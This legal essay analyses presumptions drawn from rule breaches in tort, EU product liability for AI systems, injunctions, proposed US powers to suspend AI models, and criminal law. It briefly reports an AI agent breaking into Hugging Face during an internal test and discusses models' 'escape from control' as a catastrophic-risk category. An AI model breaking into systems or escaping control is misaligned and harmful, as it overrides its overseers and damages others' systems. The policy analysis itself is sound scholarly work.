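This limit partly serves the purpose that evidence served in the subsidence case, *National Mining Association v. Babbitt*, where a presumption failed because it covered houses that mining was unlikely to damage. A court that applies *Gorris* relies on the lawmaker's judgement that the rule reduces a particular risk, rather than measuring how often a breach leads to injury, so its inference covers only that risk. Finding out which risk the lawmaker had in mind is difficult, especially when a rule has several purposes.

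It is hard to decide whether breaking a licensing rule should count as evidence of fault. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman sued an unlicensed chiropractor who she said had left her paralysed. The licensing law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment, but New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that this treatment had been unskilled. The state legislature later made unauthorised medical practice prima facie evidence of negligence in such claims, meaning it is enough to support the claim unless the other side answers it.

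### Breach as evidence: Canada and Germany

Canada's Supreme Court rejected negligence per se in *R. v. Saskatchewan Wheat Pool* (1983). The Pool, a grain cooperative, had loaded wheat infested with beetle larvae onto a ship, in breach of the Canada Grain Act. The Canadian Wheat Board sued the Pool to recover the roughly $98,000 it had paid to deal with the infestation. The Board relied on the breach alone and did not try to prove that the Pool had been careless.

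Ruling against the Board, Justice Dickson wrote that a breach may be evidence of negligence, and that a statute may offer a useful standard of reasonable conduct, but that a claimant must still prove negligence. He worried that a minor breach with no real fault could lead to liability for an enormous loss, and he thought a fine was the right response to a trivial violation. The American doctrine excuses some of these violations, but only if the violator's explanation fits a recognized excuse.

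German law is closer to the American rule. Section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for breaking a "protective statute", one meant to protect other people. Much as in *Gorris*, courts ask whether the statute was meant to protect the claimant and the interest that was harmed. Liability still requires fault, but if the statute describes the required conduct precisely enough, courts generally expect the violator to show that he was not at fault.

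German courts often use prima facie proof to establish cause. If events followed a typical pattern, the court infers the typical cause. When a drunk driver has an accident that a sober one would have avoided, for example, the court infers that alcohol was the reason. The driver only has to establish facts, such as a burst tyre, that make another cause a serious possibility. The claimant must then prove the case in full.

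### *The Pennsylvania*: proving that a breach could not matter

American maritime law has a much harsher rule on cause. In 1869 the steamship *Pennsylvania*, travelling too fast in dense fog, ran down a sailing vessel, the *Mary Troop*. The *Mary Troop* was moving and should have sounded a foghorn, but its crew was ringing a bell, the signal for a ship not under way.

In *The Pennsylvania* (1873), a steamship collided with the *Mary Troop*, which was sounding a bell instead of the horn that the rules required. The steamship was plainly at fault, but the Supreme Court held the *Mary Troop* liable as well. A ship that breaks a rule meant to prevent collisions must show that its breach "could not have been" one of the causes, not just that it probably was not. Nobody could prove that the steamship would have reacted in the same way to a horn, so the Court divided the loss between the two ships.

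A court can rarely find out what a helmsman would have done in response to a different signal. The rule puts the burden of this uncertainty on the ship that broke the signal rules, which gives crews a strong reason to follow them exactly. But it can also make a ship liable when its breach very probably had no effect. Later courts made the rule less severe. Some have refused to make ships disprove remote or speculative links, and since 1975 American courts have divided losses in proportion to fault instead of equally. A 1910 international convention abolished legal presumptions of fault in collisions, but the United States never joined it.

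A drafter who wants to help claimants establish cause can therefore choose how much a violator must prove in response. Cardozo would have accepted evidence that street lamps lit the buggy, while the *Mary Troop*'s owners had to rule out every realistic possibility that the ship's violation contributed to the collision.

### Presumed defects in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers all software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Liability does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

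Article 10 helps with the proof. Courts must presume that a product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose
- the claimant shows that the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements that are "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered"
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

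The condition on safety requirements is a modern form of the *Gorris* test. Breach of a rule on toaster insulation helps a claimant who got a shock, but not one who choked on a loose screw.

A separate presumption, that the defect caused the damage, applies once the claimant has established a defect and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with" that defect. Courts are to look mainly at similar cases, according to the German government's bill and explanatory memorandum, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

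Article 10(4) is a fallback for complicated products. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the cause after disclosure, he need only show that the defect or cause is likely. According to the German memorandum, he should explain why the proof is so difficult but does not have to prove the difficulty.

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive does not say how much evidence rebuttal requires. For ordinary presumptions in Germany, section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure places the burden of persuasion on the defendant, who must prove the contrary. The German government instead classifies the fallback presumption as a lower standard of proof for the claimant. The manufacturer could then defeat it by raising enough doubt that a defect no longer seems likely, without proving that the product was safe.

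No court has yet decided how to reconcile the directive's presumption of defect in Article 10 with Article 7, which defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. If every breach of a safety requirement met that definition, there would be nothing to presume or rebut, as with California's drink-driving offence. The two articles are consistent if Article 7 concerns how safe the product actually is, while Article 10 also covers requirements on matters such as record-keeping, where a breach is only indirect evidence about safety.

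### Where the new rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text applied from one day later, which seemed to leave products sold on 9 December under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. According to the Bundesregierung, an update brings older software under the new law only if the update substantially modifies it. This distinction matters to developers that change their AI models frequently.

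Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date, and many look certain to be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany was not listed as finished, although it had published its Act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

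Delay in transposing the directive matters to claimants because an EU directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Someone hurt by a new product in a country that has missed the deadline cannot rely directly on Article 10 against the manufacturer. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, but that may not be enough to create a presumption.

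National versions may also differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden left the word "excessive" out of the fallback, so a claimant there would need to show less difficulty. The firm regards this as a permitted choice, but that is open to doubt, since Article 3 forbids both stricter and more lenient national rules except where the directive allows them.

### An emergency call system without a log

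Suppose in January 2028 a company starts selling an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and an ambulance service buys it. A man calls with chest pain, the system ranks him as a low priority, and the ambulance takes 50 minutes. He survives with permanent heart damage. Nobody can check what the system did, because it does not record its inputs or rankings.

The AI Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use and requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Those requirements start to apply in December 2027, so the company should have complied. The man's claim against it would have five steps.

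1. **Disclosure.** The man shows the court his medical records and a recording of the call, which make his claim plausible. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its accuracy tests. If the company withholds them, the court presumes a defect. It cannot withhold a log that never existed, however, so he needs a different presumption for that.
2. **Breach.** He proves that the system could not record events and that the law required it to. If the company had used the Article 6(3) exception to treat its system as not high-risk, he would first have to show that the exception did not apply.
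3. **Purpose.** He shows that the logging rule was meant to protect against the damage he suffered. A log would not have brought the ambulance any sooner, so a strict reading of *Gorris* might defeat him. But recital 46 of the directive, which Reed Smith, a law firm, quotes in its guide to the new rules, says the presumption includes products without legally required means of logging their operation. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a directive but are not binding rules. If the court follows this one, it presumes that the system was defective.
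4. **Cause.** He argues that his heart damage is typical of the defect. This is the weakest point. If the defect is the missing log, the damage is not typical of it. If the defect is a tendency to rank urgent calls too low, late treatment and heart damage are just what one would expect. He will therefore say that the missing log raises a presumption of the ranking defect he complains about. Should the court disagree, he can use the fallback and try to show that a ranking error was likely. A recording in which he describes textbook symptoms of a heart attack would help a lot.
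5. **Loss.** He proves his lost earnings and other costs in the usual way. The Bundesregierung explains that the presumptions reach only the link between the defect and the injury, because manufacturers know no more than anyone else about what an injury costs.

The company can challenge several of these steps. It might show that the system did keep a log, but on the ambulance service's own server. It might also reconstruct the missing evidence by running the same version of the system on the recorded call. If the system ranks the call as urgent every time, and the ambulance service's records show that a dispatcher moved it down the queue, the company has a good defence on both defect and cause. It could also contest cause alone by proving that every ambulance was busy for those 50 minutes, or that the heart damage was complete before the man called.

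Other arguments would help the company much less. A test showing that the system ranks 98 percent of calls correctly does not show that it ranked this one correctly, although it would make a defect less likely under the fallback. The company cannot escape liability by proving that its engineers were careful. A dispatcher's mistake would not reduce what the company owes the man if a defect in the system also caused the damage. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would not cover a missing log, because a developer will know whether its own product keeps one.

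In Germany the man could also ask the ambulance service for its records. A&O Shearman explains that parliament extended the duty of disclosure to third parties and let courts appoint an expert to examine secrets such as source code and training data before the other side sees them. A third party that refuses disclosure may face penalties, but its refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer.

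The logging presumption would be hard to justify under the test in *Babbitt*, which requires that the breach make the presumed fact more likely than not. Systems without logs may be built more carelessly than others, but nobody has shown that most of them are dangerous. The better justification is that the manufacturer decides whether evidence will exist. Wagner (2025) points out in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* that software leaves claimants with no physical object to examine for faults. Without the presumption, a company would be easier to sue if its system recorded errors than if it recorded nothing.

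In estimating the cost of disclosure, the German government assumed that claimants would request it in a tenth of cases and that each request would take a court 30 minutes. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, replied that a claimant has nothing to lose by asking and that 30 minutes was obviously too little.

### Which AI Act duties count

The directive does not list the requirements whose breach raises a presumption, so courts will have to decide this for each duty in the AI Act. Reed Smith thinks failure to meet any of the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, including technical documentation, could count. Under the purpose test, breaches of some duties are much more likely to raise a presumption than breaches of others.

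| AI Act duty | Reason to presume a defect from a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Errors and break-ins can injure people directly | The Act asks for an "appropriate" level, so proving the breach may be as hard as proving the defect |
| Human oversight | It lets a person stop a harmful output | The fault may lie with the organisation using the system |
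| Risk management and data quality | These duties exist to find and remove hazards before sale | A faulty process may still produce a safe system |
| Event logging | Recital 46 covers it | The step from a missing log to the cause of an injury |
| Technical documentation | It can show whether anyone tested for the hazard | A gap in the file does not injure anyone |
| Reporting serious incidents | A report could prevent the next injury | It comes too late to prevent the injury it describes |
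| Registration and CE marking | They help authorities to find and check systems | They resemble the chiropractor's missing licence |

The position is even less clear for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Their providers must assess and reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. Reed Smith compares these duties to those for high-risk systems, but they are directed at large-scale harm, and a court may doubt that they were meant to protect one customer from a faulty answer. A claimant harmed by a biological weapon that a model had helped someone make would have a stronger argument. Crossing the Act's compute threshold triggers these duties but is not itself a breach, so any claimant would still have to prove that the provider neglected one of them.

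The directive also compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased recruitment system has no claim under it, even if the provider clearly broke the AI Act's rules on data quality.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

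On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those other losses. It would have added rules on evidence to national fault-based claims against companies that provide or use AI systems, but it contained no liability rules of its own, as Wagner explains.

Courts could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If it refused, they would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a defect rather than fault. Courts would also have presumed, in some circumstances, that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the defendant could have rebutted both presumptions.

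For providers of high-risk systems, the proposal listed the AI Act duties whose breach could lead to the presumption of cause: data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action. The list would have answered many of the questions in the table above. But it left out logging and technical documentation, so the missing log would not have helped the man with the heart damage prove cause.

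Ebert's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2025) summarises the objections to the proposal as legal uncertainty, slower innovation, unnecessary work and duplication of other laws. Wagner also saw no good reason for the proposal. German equality law already compensates people for discrimination, whether or not the discriminator used AI, and he thought privacy and reputation should remain matters for national law. His argument is weaker for purely financial losses, and for countries whose courts help claimants less with proof than German courts do.

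The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. Claims for these losses now depend on national law. In Germany, someone who suffers a purely financial loss could argue that the AI Act duty the company broke is a protective statute under section 823(2). In Canada, the same breach would be only evidence of negligence.

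## Stopping an activity because a rule was broken

Compensation comes after an injury, but when an inspector finds a power press without its guard, a court may have to decide whether to stop the press before anyone is hurt. The operator may lose a hand if the court waits, while the owner loses production if the court stops a harmless press, and the government rarely compensates the owner for that loss.

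If stopping a press that lacks a guard for a week costs the owner $10,000 and a crushed hand costs $1 million, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of such an injury that week is above 1 percent. A law that requires proof that an injury is likely would let the press run even at a 40 percent chance, while a law that treats the missing guard as reason enough would stop it even at one in a million.

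### Whether a breach proves irreparable harm

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. American courts traditionally grant one only to prevent irreparable harm, harm that money cannot later put right. Claimants who have proved a breach, or probably could, have often asked courts to presume such harm. The Supreme Court has dealt with whether courts should presume it in five main cases.

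| Case | Breach | Harm shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TVA v. Hill* (1978) | A federal agency was about to finish a dam that would destroy a protected fish's habitat | Loss of the only known population | The Court stopped the dam |
| *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) | The Navy's bombing practice dropped munitions into the sea without a water pollution permit | None; the trial judge found no damage to water quality | Training continued while the Navy applied for a permit |
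| *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987) | The Interior Department leased offshore oil areas without the study of Native hunting and fishing that villages said the law required | The trial judge found that exploration would not significantly restrict either | No injunction |
| *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) | The Navy trained with sonar without a full environmental impact statement (alleged) | Disputed; the Navy knew of no injured animal in 40 years of training in the area | The Court lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged |
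| *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney* (2024) | Starbucks fired workers who were organising a union (alleged) | Lower courts found that the firings could discourage others from organising | The Court set aside an order to rehire the workers and sent the case back |

The Court stopped the dam in *Hill*, though it was nearly finished and Congress had spent more than $100 million on it, because the Endangered Species Act told agencies to ensure that their projects did not jeopardise a listed species. Congress had already weighed the fish against the dam, so judges could not weigh them again. The Court did not need to presume harm, because the statute banned the harm itself and filling the reservoir would cause it. Congress exempted the project in 1979, and the agency closed the dam's gates. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the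 species came off the endangered list in 2022.

In *Romero-Barcelo*, the Navy clearly broke the law by bombing without a permit, but the Court saw the permit as a means of protecting the water, which had not been harmed. The statute also offered other ways to enforce the rule, including fines. A judge could therefore order the Navy to apply for a permit without stopping its training.

In *Amoco*, the appeals court had presumed irreparable harm whenever an agency failed to study a project's environmental effects thoroughly. The Supreme Court found no basis for this presumption in the statute. An injunction would have cost the oil companies about $70 million that they had committed to one summer's exploration. The Court also said that environmental damage is usually irreparable, so a claimant who shows that it is sufficiently likely will usually get an injunction. It then held that the statute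 did not apply offshore, so an injunction based on the presumption would have stopped the drilling even though no one had breached the statute.

In *Winter*, the Supreme Court held that a claimant who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely. The appeals court had required only a possibility of such harm once the claimants had a strong case on the breach. A claimant must also show that he will probably win, that the balance of hardships favours him and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Court didn't decide whether the Navy had broken the law, because it thought the need for trained sailors outweighed the risk to whales.

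The best argument for a presumption in such cases is that the missing study was supposed to reveal the harm. An agency that skips it leaves its opponents with less evidence, much as a company that keeps no log leaves less evidence for people claiming damages. But the lack of a study is weak evidence that the project is dangerous. A judge can partly solve this problem by ordering the study and restricting only the riskiest operations until it is done. The orders in *Winter* tried to do this by making the Navy switch off its sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

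In December 2026 Congress further limited what courts can do about environmental breaches. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes a law that restricts who may challenge a permit and what a court may order if the challenge succeeds. A letter from environmental law scholars, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), listed "No Remedy for a Proven Violation" among the law's effects. President Trump signed the law on 3 December, according to Senum in *The Foghorn Legislative Brief*.

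### Why some government suits are different

A regulator, unlike a private claimant, usually has no injury of its own and sues because Congress has decided that certain conduct harms the public. In *United States v. City and County of San Francisco* (1940), the city was selling electricity through a private company, although Congress had let it build a reservoir in Yosemite National Park on the condition that it not do so. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction without asking whether the sales hurt anyone.

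Many lower courts have reasoned in the same way when a statute authorises an agency to seek injunctions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has generally had to show a violation and a reasonable likelihood of another, but not irreparable harm. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, can obtain a preliminary injunction under a statute that requires judges to weigh the equities and consider the agency's likelihood of success, but doesn't mention irreparable harm.

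Government agencies are not automatically excused from showing likely harm, as *Starbucks* shows. The labour board could ask a court for temporary relief that the court thought "just and proper". Some appeals courts had required little more than reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that this general wording leaves the ordinary four-part test in place, so the board must show likely irreparable harm as a private claimant would. Courts have not yet settled how far the ruling applies to statutes with different wording.

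Congress can create a presumption of irreparable harm by statute. After a 2006 patent ruling, several appeals courts stopped presuming such harm in trademark cases. A 2020 statute restored a rebuttable presumption for claimants who prove infringement or show that they probably will.

Even mandatory language can leave judges some discretion. A wartime price-control law provided that a court "shall" grant an "injunction, restraining order, or other order" against violators. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), a department store had overcharged customers by mistake and had already corrected its procedures. The Supreme Court held that the words "other order" allowed the judge to refuse an injunction. A drafter who wants a breach alone to guarantee an injunction has to remove that discretion, as one of the AI bills does.

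### Statutes that require danger

Other statutes let the government stop an activity without proving that a rule was broken, but it must prove danger. The main federal waste law lets EPA act when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". The law covers even careful companies, and individuals can sue under a similar provision.

"May present" requires less certainty than the "likely" harm standard in *Winter*, and courts read "endangerment" as a threat of harm, so the agency needn't wait for an injury. The threat must be imminent, but the illness may come years later. The threat must also exist when the case begins. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a restaurant company had spent $211,000 removing oil-contaminated soil and sued the previous owners three years later. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the contamination no longer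 endangered anyone.

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), an iron ore plant in Minnesota was discharging 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, and asbestos-like fibres had reached Duluth's drinking water. The trial judge shut the plant in April 1974, but the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended his order two days later. It eventually held that the fibres gave reasonable grounds for medical concern, although no one could say how probable illness was. It therefore required the company to stop the discharge but allowed it reasonable time to build a disposal site on land. Under the waste and water laws, judges can decide how quickly an activity must stop based on the strength of the evidence.

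Statutes also differ in who decides first. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger orders the miners out immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. An OSHA inspector can only warn the employer and the workers, and the Labor Secretary must ask a federal judge to stop the work. The proposals for AI differ in the same way.

### Blocking an AI model

The European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce risks if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only the request to reduce risks requires such concern. For a withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate", though EU law also requires the Commission's measures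 to be proportionate.

A provider that ignores one of these requests faces a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may demand information and hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU courts, but the decision stays in effect unless the court suspends it. The power concerns models on the European market, so it doesn't let the Commission stop a training run in California.

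The clearest U.S. text is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer has broken no rule. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape from control.

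The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Suppose he issues one on 1 March.

1. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if the risk is too urgent.
2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but his own department holds the hearing.
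3. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest, unless he has replaced it with a final order, for which he must make a full written finding.
4. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on a new finding.

No court could review the order before it became final, except on constitutional claims, so a developer might wait six weeks to see a judge. The judge would then consider only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This process heavily favours the government at the start, but the deadlines limit how long a model can be kept switched off on a weak case.

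Once an order is in place, if the developer violates it or is about to, the court "shall issue an injunction, restraining order, or other order requiring compliance", without any showing of irreparable harm. The words "requiring compliance" remove most of the discretion that judges had under the price-control law in *Hecht*. The bill therefore requires proof of danger to obtain the order, but a breach is enough to enforce it. Fines would run to $10 million a day.

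The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill and that the bill would set no binding federal safety standards.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues note that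 these powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The government would not have to prove anything to keep an unapproved model off the market, and releasing one would be a breach even if the model was not dangerous. American law treats food additives the same way.

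Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated a draft bill with a much stricter test for halting a model, as Politico reported in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The judge could grant the request only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of the same size as in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

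Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation that seem to go further. They include independent testing, with government authority to block models found unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

The American government has already stopped two models without any of these bills. Anthropic suspended access to them on 12 June 2026 because of export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export law lets the department require a licence, for national security or foreign policy reasons, before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The department doesn't have to prove in court that the company broke a rule or that the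 technology is about to hurt anyone, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, might still be able to use export controls. Anthropic's draft would bar every other department and agency from suspending a model.

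| Power | Status in early December 2026 | What the government must show | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 93 | In force | That a withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced, under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unacceptable danger, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order | Commerce Secretary |
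| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Nothing; the developer needs approval | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated privately | Imminent risk of a listed kind | Federal judge |
| Export controls | In force | Neither a breach nor an imminent danger | Commerce Department |

None of the American bills is likely to pass in its present form. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. Democrats lead the latest versions of the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals, which together have one Republican backer.

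Another proposal applies only after something has gone wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill under which companies would report certain incidents to the Homeland Security Department, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

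### Approval before release or proof in court

The best case for prior approval begins with releases that cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and no court can recall the copies. A judge deciding whether a risk was imminent would also depend on evidence held mostly by the company. Under an approval scheme the developer must produce that evidence, and the wish to avoid delay gives it a reason to test thoroughly. Congress reversed the burden of proof for food additives for much the same reason.

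Approval has to come early enough to prevent harm. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the model behind it had not been released. The SAFE AI Act addresses this with tests before internal use.

The best argument for requiring proof in court is that officials can be wrong, slow or biased, and that a halt hurts many people besides the developer. Hospitals, programmers and security teams may rely on a model that the government suspends. The June episode strengthens this argument. CNA notes that the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. The company then lost the use of its best models for almost three weeks. A judge would have made the department produce its evidence, and it would have been harder to suspect a judge of punishing the company for a political quarrel.

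Approval also requires enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the government's AI testing centre. If the staff cannot keep up, they either approve models they do not understand or delay harmless ones.

Requiring proof of danger in court can also leave a small chance of a very large harm unchecked. If a model had a 5 percent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the expected loss would be 500 lives, but a judge applying *Winter* might refuse to stop it because the harm was not likely. Anthropic's draft refers to a foreseeable risk, which may be easier to show, but it also requires the risk to be near. A drafter who prefers courts could borrow the phrase "may present" from the waste law, which would let a judge act on a small chance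 of a very large harm and, as in *Reserve Mining*, order something short of a complete halt.

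## Punishing a breach that endangered no one

If a court wrongly stops a power press, the owner loses some production, and if a carmaker recalls cars that were safe, it loses the cost of the repairs. A wrongful criminal conviction is worse because the owner may go to prison and will have a record that marks him as a wrongdoer. Prosecutors must therefore prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and a presumption that works well in a recall can be unfair in a criminal trial.

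Suppose that inspectors find 100 unguarded presses, 77 of which are dangerous. If a regulator presumes that all 100 are dangerous and orders the owners to fit guards, 23 owners buy a guard they did not need. Now suppose that endangering workers is a crime, and that the court presumes danger from the missing guard unless the owner disproves it. If none of the owners has good evidence, the court convicts all 100, although 23 of them endangered no one.

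A legislature can avoid the presumption by making it a crime to run a press without a guard, much as California made it an offence to drive above a blood alcohol limit. The court would still convict those 23 owners, but for running an unguarded press, which they had done. Courts have mostly scrutinised the presumptions and left legislatures free to define the crimes.

### Presumptions in American trials

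In 1965 customs officers in Texas found marijuana in the car of Timothy Leary, a psychologist who promoted psychedelic drugs. Federal law made it a crime to transport marijuana knowing that someone had imported it illegally. A jury could infer that knowledge from possession alone, unless the defendant gave an explanation for his possession that satisfied the jury.

In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless there is "substantial assurance" that the proven fact makes the presumed fact more likely than not. The Court was willing to assume that most of the country's marijuana came from Mexico, but a significant amount did not, so it did not follow that most people who had the drug knew that theirs was imported. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Court upheld a similar presumption for heroin because virtually all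 heroin was imported. It rejected the presumption for cocaine, much of which came from domestic producers.

In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when "more likely than not", a low standard for a criminal case, is enough. Police had stopped a speeding car and seen two loaded handguns in the open handbag of a 16-year-old girl. Under New York law, a gun in a car was presumptive evidence that everyone in the car possessed it, and the jury convicted the girl and the three men with her.

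Under the Court's approach, if the judge tells jurors that they *may* infer possession, the inference only has to be more likely than not on the facts of that case. If the judge tells them that they *must* presume possession unless the defendant brings evidence against it, the presumption has to be valid in general. If the prosecutor relies on that presumption alone, the proven fact must establish the presumed fact beyond reasonable doubt.

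The New York instruction was permissive, and five of the nine justices upheld it. They thought it unlikely that a teenage girl was the only person in the car with control over two heavy pistols. The four dissenters objected that the jury might have relied only on the men's presence in the car. The legal scholar Schmolesky called the majority's account of the Court's earlier cases "revisionist history".

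Later cases have been strict about mandatory presumptions. In *Carella v. California* (1989), a judge had told jurors to presume that a man had embezzled a rental car if he did not return it within five days after the rental ended. He had clearly broken the rental agreement, but that did not prove theft, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the instruction relieved the state of its burden of proving every element of the crime.

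A prosecutor could therefore probably ask jurors to infer danger from a missing guard if the operator fed the press by hand. But the judge could not require them to presume it unless nearly every unguarded press was dangerous. American legislatures may be able to avoid this limit by making harmlessness a defence instead of making danger an element of the crime. Under *Patterson v. New York* (1977), a state can make the accused prove a defence, as long as the prosecution proves every element of the crime as the legislature defined it.

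### Reasonable limits in Europe and Canada

In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Amosi Salabiaku, who went to a Paris airport in July 1979 to collect a parcel of African food. When he could not find it, an airline official showed him a padlocked trunk with no name on it and advised him to leave it alone because it might contain prohibited goods. Salabiaku took it through the customs channel for people with nothing to declare. Officers forced the lock and found ten kilograms of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later, a parcel with his name on it turned up in Brussels, containing manioc flour, palm oil, pimento and peanut butter.

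The French appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because he might have believed that the trunk was his. But it upheld his conviction and 100,000-franc fine for the customs offence of smuggling. The customs code deemed anyone in possession of contraband liable for the offence. A defendant could escape liability only by proving an event beyond his control that he could neither have foreseen nor avoided, such as the absolute impossibility of knowing what a package contained.

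The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. States may punish an objective fact without proof of intent or negligence, and they may use presumptions in criminal law if they keep them "within reasonable limits". Those limits must reflect how much the accused stands to lose and leave him able to defend himself. The French courts had weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically, and Salabiaku had ignored a warning. The judges considered only how the code had been applied to him, so the ruling gives drafters little certainty about how strong a presumption can be.

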